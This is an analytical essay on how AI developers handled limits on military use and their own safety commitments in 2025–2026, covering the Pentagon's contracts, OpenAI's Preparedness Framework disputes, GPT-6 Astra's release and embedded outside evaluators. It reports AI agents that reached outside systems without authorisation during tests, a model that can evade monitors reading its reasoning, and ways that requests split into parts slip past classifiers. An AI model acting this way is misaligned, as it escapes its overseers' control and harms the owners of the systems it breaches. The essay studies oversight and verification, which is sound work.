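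Almost every AI developer manipulates its models in the majority's sense. For example, a company that trains a chatbot not to explain how to make nerve gas has deliberately limited what the chatbot does. National Law Review argues that the ruling could even reach ordinary software, since a supplier can, for instance, send out updates or cut off a customer that doesn't pay. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also objects to the decision's breadth in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

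The statute still requires the Department to find that the risk is significant and that milder measures aren't reasonably available. But the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on both points. If nearly every supplier fits the definition and judges rarely question those findings, a supplier is safe mainly because the Department doesn't object to its limits.

OpenAI runs its models for the Department in the cloud, keeps full control of their safety software and can update that software at any time, which gives it more power to change a working system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Yet the Department reached its agreement with OpenAI on 27 February, the day it announced Anthropic's exclusion. The Department can defend the different treatment on the grounds that OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes, and so had promised not to use that power against lawful orders. But that defence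 depends on trusting OpenAI to keep its promise, because the Department has less technical protection against changes by OpenAI than it had against changes by Anthropic.

The ruling gives a company that wants both firm limits and military customers an unfortunate incentive to keep its limits in the contract and not build them into the model. This reduces the company's legal risk, but the limits would do more good in the model.

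### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any previous one for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. The company has published the language it considers relevant, but not the whole contract.

The first clause lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The protocols might add some restraint, but the published text doesn't identify them. Any lawful use that the later clauses don't exclude is therefore allowed.

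The next sentence says the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack. If a weapon has passed the senior reviews and no rule requires human control over it, this sentence doesn't stop OpenAI's system from directing it. The limit also doesn't cover recommending targets to an officer, because a system that does so isn't directing weapons "independently".

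The contract likewise bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that the same authorities reserve for a human. OpenAI describes this as protecting one of its red lines, but the clause has no effect where no authority reserves the decision for a human.

OpenAI also argues that its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That need is largely real for a drone that has to keep flying after an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a system that chooses targets on a distant server and sends them to weapons over a working link. The cloud restriction rules out some of the weapons that people fear, but probably not all.

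The original surveillance clause forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and orders. A critic could fairly object that this would allow constrained monitoring of millions of people. A separate sentence barred use for domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it, so it added almost nothing to existing law.

On 2 March, OpenAI announced stronger wording, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. This is the best clause in the published text because it probably forbids something that the law allows. It also covers all domestic surveillance, while Anthropic's limit covered only mass surveillance.

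The amendment has two weaknesses. It begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might use to argue that lawful surveillance remains permitted, although the sentence about purchased data makes that argument harder. It also covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance, so it doesn't address Amodei's earlier warning that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

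OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic surveillance, would not use its services without a new agreement. But the assurance isn't in the two sentences of new contract language that OpenAI published, so outsiders can't tell whether it is binding. A new agreement could also lift the restriction without any change to the existing one.

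OpenAI says its contract fixes the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood when it was signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date, which lawyers would usually take to mean whatever policy applies at the time. This became important in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. An unpublished clause may settle the question in OpenAI's favour.

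Amodei was the harshest critic. In an internal memo that The Information published, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Department of telling "straight up lies". He ran a competitor that had just lost the government's business, so his view should carry less weight. But Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, similarly concluded that the contract did not give OpenAI the kind of free-standing right to forbid lawful uses that Anthropic had wanted.

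An absolute ban is of little use if the supplier can't detect a violation, and OpenAI says its own software and security-cleared staff can detect one. Its contract may therefore protect some limits better in practice than Anthropic's, even though its wording is weaker. The March amendment makes the two companies' limits on surveillance roughly comparable, but Anthropic's wording on autonomous weapons was much stricter.

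The two approaches would give different results if the Department ordered something lawful that crossed one of OpenAI's red lines. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, so it could presumably block the request, but it has also agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes. The published text doesn't settle which term prevails. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, blocking the request could also expose OpenAI to the same designation Anthropic received.

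### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI received an agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received similar ones in July. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses of its systems in classified work. No published text shows that xAI asked for any exception.

Google reached a classified agreement in April. According to The Information, it permits "any lawful government purpose" and states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The condition seems grammatically to apply to both uses, so the agreement might allow mass surveillance with appropriate oversight. Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If the report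 is accurate, the text sets out the parties' expectations more than it binds the Department.

Hundreds of Google employees had urged the company to refuse the agreement. A similar protest in 2018 ended Google's work on Project Maven, but this one failed. Google had removed the ban on weapons work from its published principles in 2025, so the agreement didn't breach them.

On 1 May the Department announced that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several other companies would provide AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The announcement didn't include their contracts, which may contain exceptions.

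| Supplier | General permission | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | How the terms became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its exclusion | Listed uses, with most restrictions open to negotiation | Prohibited | Mass surveillance prohibited | Court records |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Prohibited only where a rule requires human control | Intentional surveillance prohibited | Extracts that OpenAI published |
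| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" happen without appropriate human control | "Should not" happen on a mass scale without appropriate oversight | A news report |
| xAI | All lawful uses | No published exception | No published exception | A news report |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | A Department announcement |

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. These agreements largely support his claim. They also fit the model in which only one company keeps a limit and can't stop a competitor from taking a contract it refuses.

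### What refusal cost and gained

Anthropic stood to lose much more than the $200 million agreement. It told the California court that the full set of measures would eliminate 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government didn't rebut these figures, but they are forecasts by a party to the case. Anthropic's losses up to that point were smaller. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it to express doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a rival model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

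Lin's order of 26 March prevented much of the damage. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may still allow some of it, because contractors can't use Claude to carry out contracts that contain the ban. National Law Review warns it is unclear whether the ban covers a contractor's accounting software or a tool that staff share across several projects, so some firms may drop Anthropic altogether.

The majority in Washington doubted that the designation had seriously harmed Anthropic, noting that its reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. But investors may have valued the company for reasons unrelated to the dispute, and it might have been worth more without the exclusion. Lin gave little weight to growth after March because her order had been protecting the company.

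Anthropic's refusal brought it public support. Claude reached the top of Apple's US free-app chart the weekend after the exclusion. In the D.C. Circuit, outsiders filed fifteen briefs for Anthropic and one, written by Thayer, for the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Many of them were defending free speech or fair procurement and may have had no view on autonomous weapons. The surge in downloads also doesn't show that customers will pay more for a company's principles.

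Anthropic's technology probably protected it more than its supporters did. In April it announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and White House officials were soon discussing ways to work with the company on it. News reports cited in the California order described the NSA and NASA deploying Mythos, although the NSA belongs to the Department that had designated Anthropic a risk. A company with an ordinary product might not have survived the same treatment.

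Anthropic's refusal may also have improved OpenAI's contract. Anthropic had complained that existing law didn't deal with AI surveillance, and within days OpenAI obtained a clause on commercially purchased data. The timing makes it likely that the refusal had an influence, though OpenAI's staff and customers were also pressing it to explain the deal. OpenAI says it asked the Department to offer the same terms to every lab and that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

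For other companies, the most important change is that refusing the Department's terms can now cost much more than the contract. The earlier model of an unshared limit included only the loss of the contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, while the losses it feared in 2026 were at least twenty times as large. Trade associations told the California court that their members now fear similar treatment. A supplier with a weaker product could therefore decide never to write down a limit that the Department might dislike, and no court record would show that it had considered one.

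## What frontier developers did when their own limits became costly

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested limits the company had set on a customer. Developers also make promises about their own work, such as to publish safety tests or halt training. Keeping these promises mainly delays the developer, and rivals can use that time to catch up or pull ahead.

### Safety reports that came late or never

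The easiest of these promises to keep is to publish a safety report, usually called a system card or model card, when a new model comes out. In the White House commitments of 2023, Google and OpenAI promised such reports for all significant new models. Anyone can check whether a report came out on release day, so the dates are not in dispute.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental, but it had opened the model to free users within days. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The White House commitments set no deadline for reports, so the three-week delay didn't clearly break them, but people were using the model before they could read how Google had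 tested it.

On 7 February 2025, before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "remains committed to fulfilling the voluntary commitments made at previous summits". Five days earlier it had released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, without a system card. OpenAI published the card on 25 February, when it offered the tool to more subscribers. It published no card for GPT-4.1, which it released that April. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so wouldn't get one. That description was fair, since OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, but exempting GPT-4.1 on that basis means that OpenAI decides which of its models the commitments cover.

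xAI had less of an excuse. It presented Grok 4 as the most capable model in the world in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly called the omission reckless. Criticism from a competitor's employee is a weak penalty, but xAI faced few others.

Outsiders can't tell from a late report whether the company finished its tests and was slow to write them up, or released the model before it had finished testing, which would be much more serious.

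### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's next disputed release led to a disagreement about the meaning of a few words. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the lower of the two capability thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledged that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. The company called its approach precautionary, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

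The framework requires protection against misuse before OpenAI releases such a model. It also requires safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI considers these safeguards necessary only if a model combines High cyber skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

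The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, but not much. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the description of one of the risks that High models pose, but the list of required safeguards next to it has no such condition. Under the heading of long-range autonomy, the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category.

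OpenAI set out its narrower reading in the safety report that came with the model. A company can sincerely discover that it worded a rule badly, but OpenAI's clarification would have been more convincing before the rule got in the way. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI may also have broken the law, because since January 2026 California has required large developers to follow their own frameworks. No regulator or court appears to have settled the question. The Midas Project relied on public documents and couldn't see OpenAI's internal safeguards.

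### Astra and the instruction to halt

The framework sets a much heavier restriction for models that reach its higher threshold, Critical. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. OpenAI had no such model when it wrote this in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

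On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber skills in GPT-6 Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was on the market less than four weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reported | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that missed new security requirements | Additional safeguards for any model "forecasted to reach" Critical |
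| 18 August | Many Astra workloads and its largest planned training run were still on hold | The same |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra | The same |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were good enough for release | A halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and enough protection during development |
| 3 September | It released Astra with restricted cyber features | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

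OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. Some training and testing continued in August because that work met the new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This was consistent with the framework if those requirements amounted to a Critical standard. They were strict, and included isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model and automatic monitoring of everything Astra did with tools. But OpenAI described them in blog posts and had not added them to the framework. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 edition still appears to be the latest public one. OpenAI therefore seems to have reached the Critical level before making the framework update it had expected to make first.

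The timing of the designation also made the rule easier to satisfy. In February OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without firm evidence. In August it was similarly unsure whether Astra had reached Critical, a more dangerous level, but it did not give the model that designation until 1 September. OpenAI announced the designation and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same paragraphs of *Path to Astra* (2026), so it never had to stop work on a model it officially considered Critical. OpenAI probably achieved much of the rule's purpose, but it is doubtful whether it followed the rule as written.

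Two critics believed that OpenAI had reached the Critical level even earlier, with a different model. In July, OpenAI agents reached outside systems without authorisation during testing. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune that month that an internal model involved in the incident looked "awfully like" a Critical one, and the founder of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI has never classed that model as Critical. The critics were relying on public accounts and may be wrong, but under the framework only OpenAI decides a model's official classification.

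By OpenAI's own estimate, complying took considerable computing power, with its new monitoring using about 20% as much as the work being monitored. Complying also made the product less convenient for customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for hacking and stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber features at first. The rest of the model went to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

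OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra largely on its own tests. When testers tried to trick Astra into forbidden cyber work, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. Another test set very hard hacking tasks, with tempting targets outside the permitted area. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

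OpenAI also disclosed in the system card that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning when testers tell it to try. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards behind the release, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the weakness. It did not invoke its clause on careless rivals, and claimed to have met its ordinary standard. But the framework lets OpenAI's leadership decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

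### Pauses that no rule clearly required

OpenAI began pausing work before it had any official doubts about Astra. Immediately after the July incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

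The framework didn't clearly require this. OpenAI had rated none of its models above High, and the framework requires it to review safeguards that aren't working as expected but doesn't require it to stop training in the meantime. The company seems to have done more here than it had promised.

OpenAI held its largest planned run until 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it restarted, so the company resumed its most important commercial work before it had secured everything else. It had, however, given safety research priority on the newly secured systems.

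In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had announced a broader pause, covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models, after agents under test had again reached outside systems without authorisation. A few days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding the model back to meet its safety standards.

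Giving up a planned release is stronger evidence of restraint than a few weeks' delay. The framework also requires this if a dangerous model's safeguards aren't good enough. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost less than a company with no other leading product would have. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a cautious software company might have held it back even without a safety framework. OpenAI has confirmed its decision, but outsiders know about the test results behind it only from the company and the press.

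Anthropic also paused some of its work. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its agents, too, had reached outside systems without authorisation during tests. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause six months before the post.

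This is less contradictory than it looks, because the old pledge could have stopped Anthropic's training indefinitely, whatever its competitors did. The summer pause covered part of the training, lasted weeks and allowed the company to fix a known fault.

OpenAI was also slowing down that summer, so each company probably lost less ground than it would have alone. There is no public evidence that they coordinated. Both had just had the same kind of accident, which could explain why they stopped at about the same time without any agreement.

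Neither of the conditional promises in Anthropic's current policy clearly required its pause, so the company was more cautious in August than the policy would have suggested. The deleted pledge still matters, because a voluntary pause for repairs is no evidence that Anthropic would accept a long pause that benefited only its rivals.

### Why the companies stopped

The companies were probably cautious partly because of their legal exposure. Breaking into someone else's computer is illegal in most countries, so each new incident could have added to their liability. California's law also gave OpenAI a reason to take its own framework seriously. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document explaining how its practices matched the requirements of California and the European Union.

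In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit came too late to cause the summer's pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated a similar suit. Fear of liability could explain why OpenAI cut off internet access first. It less fully explains why OpenAI held back the largest training run while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned, because no law clearly required that delay.

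Customers who let an AI agent into their systems need it to stay within its permitted limits, but they also don't want false alarms to interrupt their work. At Astra's launch, OpenAI accepted more interruptions than it intended in the long run and promised to reduce them later. This suggests that it worried more about a serious failure than about annoying its customers for a few weeks.

Public pressure was also growing. In the week of Astra's release, two US lawmakers introduced the first bill to pause AI development, which Semafor described as largely symbolic. This pressure explains the companies' announcements better than the first pauses. OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately after the July incident but didn't publish a full account until 18 August. If it had paused mainly for show, it would presumably have publicised the pause sooner.

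Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that the pause would last "as long as it takes to get there" and that teams could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements. She may well have meant it, and the pause did cause delays. But it is hard to tell whether OpenAI acted from conviction or self-interest, because a model that can escape a test environment can also attack its developer. OpenAI's framework lists the company's own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical model.

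All these motives favored a pause in the summer of 2026, so the episode can't show which was decisive. The danger was also no longer just a forecast, because it had already caused incidents that embarrassed both companies. A more revealing test would be a danger that threatens only outsiders, has not yet caused an accident, and would take many months to fix while rivals continue.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

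The same incidents led to new promises. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to its systems. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. He promised "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant part as a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could therefore satisfy the accord while giving them much less access than Amodei and Altman had promised.

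Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI, in talks with the evaluators, had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That worry is legitimate, but evaluators may need to disclose those secrets to explain why a model is dangerous. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the talks.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions.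 METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights so far. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic was also starting work with Accenture, a consulting company.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a specific task, and Apollo's is to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another group had only six days on site when they investigated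 the July incident.

The terms are still more restrictive than an employee's. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Mother Jones' publisher has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral critic. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

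In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention the pledge. If OpenAI now measures itself against the accord alone, it has replaced a demanding promise with an easier one without announcing the change. It may instead be planning to widen access later, as the words "first phase" suggest.

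Apollo did win some protection against a misleading report. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

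The two companies can be compared fairly directly because METR is the evaluator at both. Anthropic had given METR access close to an employee's within five weeks of the pledge, while OpenAI had offered it a narrower arrangement after nine weeks. By December, Anthropic had largely carried out the first step of its promise, and OpenAI had carried out part of a similar one. Apollo's four months run until about March 2027, so its two reports were still months away. The other four companies that signed the accord had made no comparable pledge on employee-level access, and much less is publicly known about what they have done to carry out the accord.

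## What outsiders can check and what law adds

Embedded evaluators can now watch some of what Anthropic and OpenAI do with their own models. No similar arrangement is publicly known for the militaries that buy those models, so a supplier that limits military use has to check compliance another way.

### What a supplier can learn about military use

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could enforce its limits on the Department of War only through a contract. Anthropic also had no direct view of how the Department used Claude. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Evidence of a breach may therefore exist where Anthropic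 can't see it. An inspector inside the government could examine that evidence without showing Anthropic anything.

OpenAI could end its contract if the Department broke the terms, and it claims that running its own classifiers in the cloud lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". This gives OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic, because OpenAI's software can at least process the requests. How much OpenAI can learn from them depends on whether their text contains any sign of a forbidden purpose.

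A classifier estimates how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category, such as requests for help with nerve agents. It works best when the words are suspicious. Suppose an analyst uploads the location records of 5,000 phones and asks which of them spent the night at the same address. If the records contain only device numbers, the classifier can't tell whether the phones belong to a foreign militia or to people who attended a protest in Ohio. The analyst could also link phones to homes in one request and homes to names in another, so that each looks like routine data processing. Software that compared requests over several weeks might detect the pattern, but only if the Department let OpenAI keep classified requests for that long.

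The limit on autonomous weapons is even harder to check this way. A request to rank the vehicles in an image by how much they resemble missile launchers doesn't show how the ranking will be used. An officer may study it for an hour, or another program may send the first entry straight to a drone. Any human decision takes place outside the model, so to check the limit, OpenAI would have to know how the Department had connected the model to its weapons. OpenAI's cleared engineers working with the Department may know this, but its classifiers can't detect it from the requests.

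False alarms add to the work. If a million requests a day included 100 forbidden ones, a classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 90 real violations and about 10,000 innocent requests. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Someone with a clearance would have to sort through the flags, and would often need to ask the Department what a request was for. The answer could be false, just as the hackers who used Claude in 2025 falsely claimed to be testing defences.

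Bengio and colleagues conclude that monitoring can prevent some undesired behaviour but has substantial limitations. They add that people can use and modify a model with downloadable weights without oversight by its developer. A supplier of such a model, such as Meta with Llama, can't monitor military use unless it also runs the system.

Even if OpenAI's staff discovered a violation, they probably couldn't lawfully describe classified details in public. Outsiders might learn only that the company had ended its contract.

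### Recording who approved an attack

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be fairly easy to inspect, since bomb bays and missile mounts are visible. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, according to the physicist Jürgen Altmann. A ban only on autonomous attacks would let countries keep those drones, but inspectors couldn't tell from the outside whether a drone complied.

The same drone can wait for a person's command or attack without one, depending on its software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that the conversion could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Armed forces are very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read the code, and even if they did, they could install a different version after the inspectors left. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control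 for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for technical ways to verify it.

Outsiders might still detect a secret programme, because effective autonomous weapons need extensive testing. That argument is weaker in wartime, when an army can test new software on the battlefield under nominal human supervision.

Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking afterwards that a person ordered each attack. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes an updated version of the scheme, which works as follows:

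1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible.
2. A program turns this recording into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording. Nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time.
4. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fired.
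5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes regularly, while each army keeps its own recordings.
6. Months later, the inspectors ask for the recordings of certain attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious, and compute the hashes again. If the codes match, nobody has changed the recordings.

If the station logged the command at 14:02:10, the command could have caused a shot at 14:02:12 but not one at 14:02:08. Inspectors would have reason to ask about an attack if a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or if a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control.

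Matching hashes prove that nobody altered the recording later, but they can't prove that it wasn't misleading to begin with. Software could issue the command while a soldier sat with both hands on the controls. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving who gave a command is difficult, and Altmann writes that ways of cheating need systematic study. An army could also keep unregistered drones without glass boxes.

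The scheme is harder to apply to drones that destroy themselves in an attack, because they would have to send their data to the control station before impact, and jamming may already have cut the link. It would therefore be least reliable under jamming, which is also when armies have the strongest reason to use autonomy. It might still work if the operator chose the target before the jamming began and the drone only had to complete the approach.

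The recordings could also help expose cursory approvals, since they would show what the operator saw and for how long. But they cover only the period just before the attack, so an investigator would need other records to tell whether analysts had studied the target for days. Gubrud and Altmann would also require commanders to be able to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. None of the four military rules compared earlier is that strict, and an officer who trusted Lavender's list would not meet the requirement.

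Altmann expects the scheme to cost little compared with the weapons, because armies already record remote attacks. It still needs development and testing. States could try it before any treaty exists by giving the codes to a trusted intermediary, so a military that claims to keep people in control could voluntarily start collecting evidence.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In the earlier model of two rivals, a higher chance of detection always helped to sustain restraint. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the inspections needed to raise that chance can make an agreement unacceptable, because an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Sometimes no level of inspection can deter cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable.

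In their model, one state may arm secretly while another watches. In each period an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G more to the state than what it would get if the deal collapsed. The rival detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, and always notices a successful one. S is the value that both states gain by avoiding an arms race or a war, and δ is the discount factor. A deal without inspections is possible only if

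δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose when the rival finds out and ends the deal. The right side is what it can expect to gain from the attempt. With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 1, G = 6 and k = 0.09, the right side is 0.45 and τ must be at least 44%. If spies and satellites provide only 20%, the deal needs inspections. These might raise τ to 60%, but they might also show the inspecting state where to strike, and it could then do better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

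Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms competitions that account for almost 40% of all global arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments could not be sure that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and this uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which rivals could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor from a distance.

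The trade-off is probably severe for classified AI. A Chinese inspector checking that the United States kept people in control of attacks would want to see prompts, target lists and the connections between programs, and these would reveal what American intelligence knew. An inspector who managed to copy a model's weights would also acquire the capability itself, whereas someone inspecting a tank factory can't leave with the tanks.

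*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) observes that small satellites and AI can help states monitor an agreement, but that the information they collect can also give those states a military advantage. Hash codes carry less of this risk because they reveal nothing useful on their own, and an army hands over the underlying recordings only later and only for selected attacks.

Rivals could more safely count AI chips or measure a data centre's power use, much as they once counted battleships. These measurements could support a limit on how much computing power militaries have, but they wouldn't show what the computers were doing. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable. Countries that expect the winner of an AI race to gain a lasting monopoly may never accept being vulnerable.

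Checks within one country avoid much of the problem. A cleared congressional committee could examine how the Department uses AI without revealing anything to China. The committee could then, without publishing the evidence, tell the public whether the Department was following its rules, although people who distrusted the committee would have little reason to believe it.

### How Microsoft learned about its customer

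Microsoft's decision to cut off an Israeli intelligence unit shows how a supplier can learn of a breach when its own checks fail. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023, according to Fortune. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and found no evidence that Israel had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

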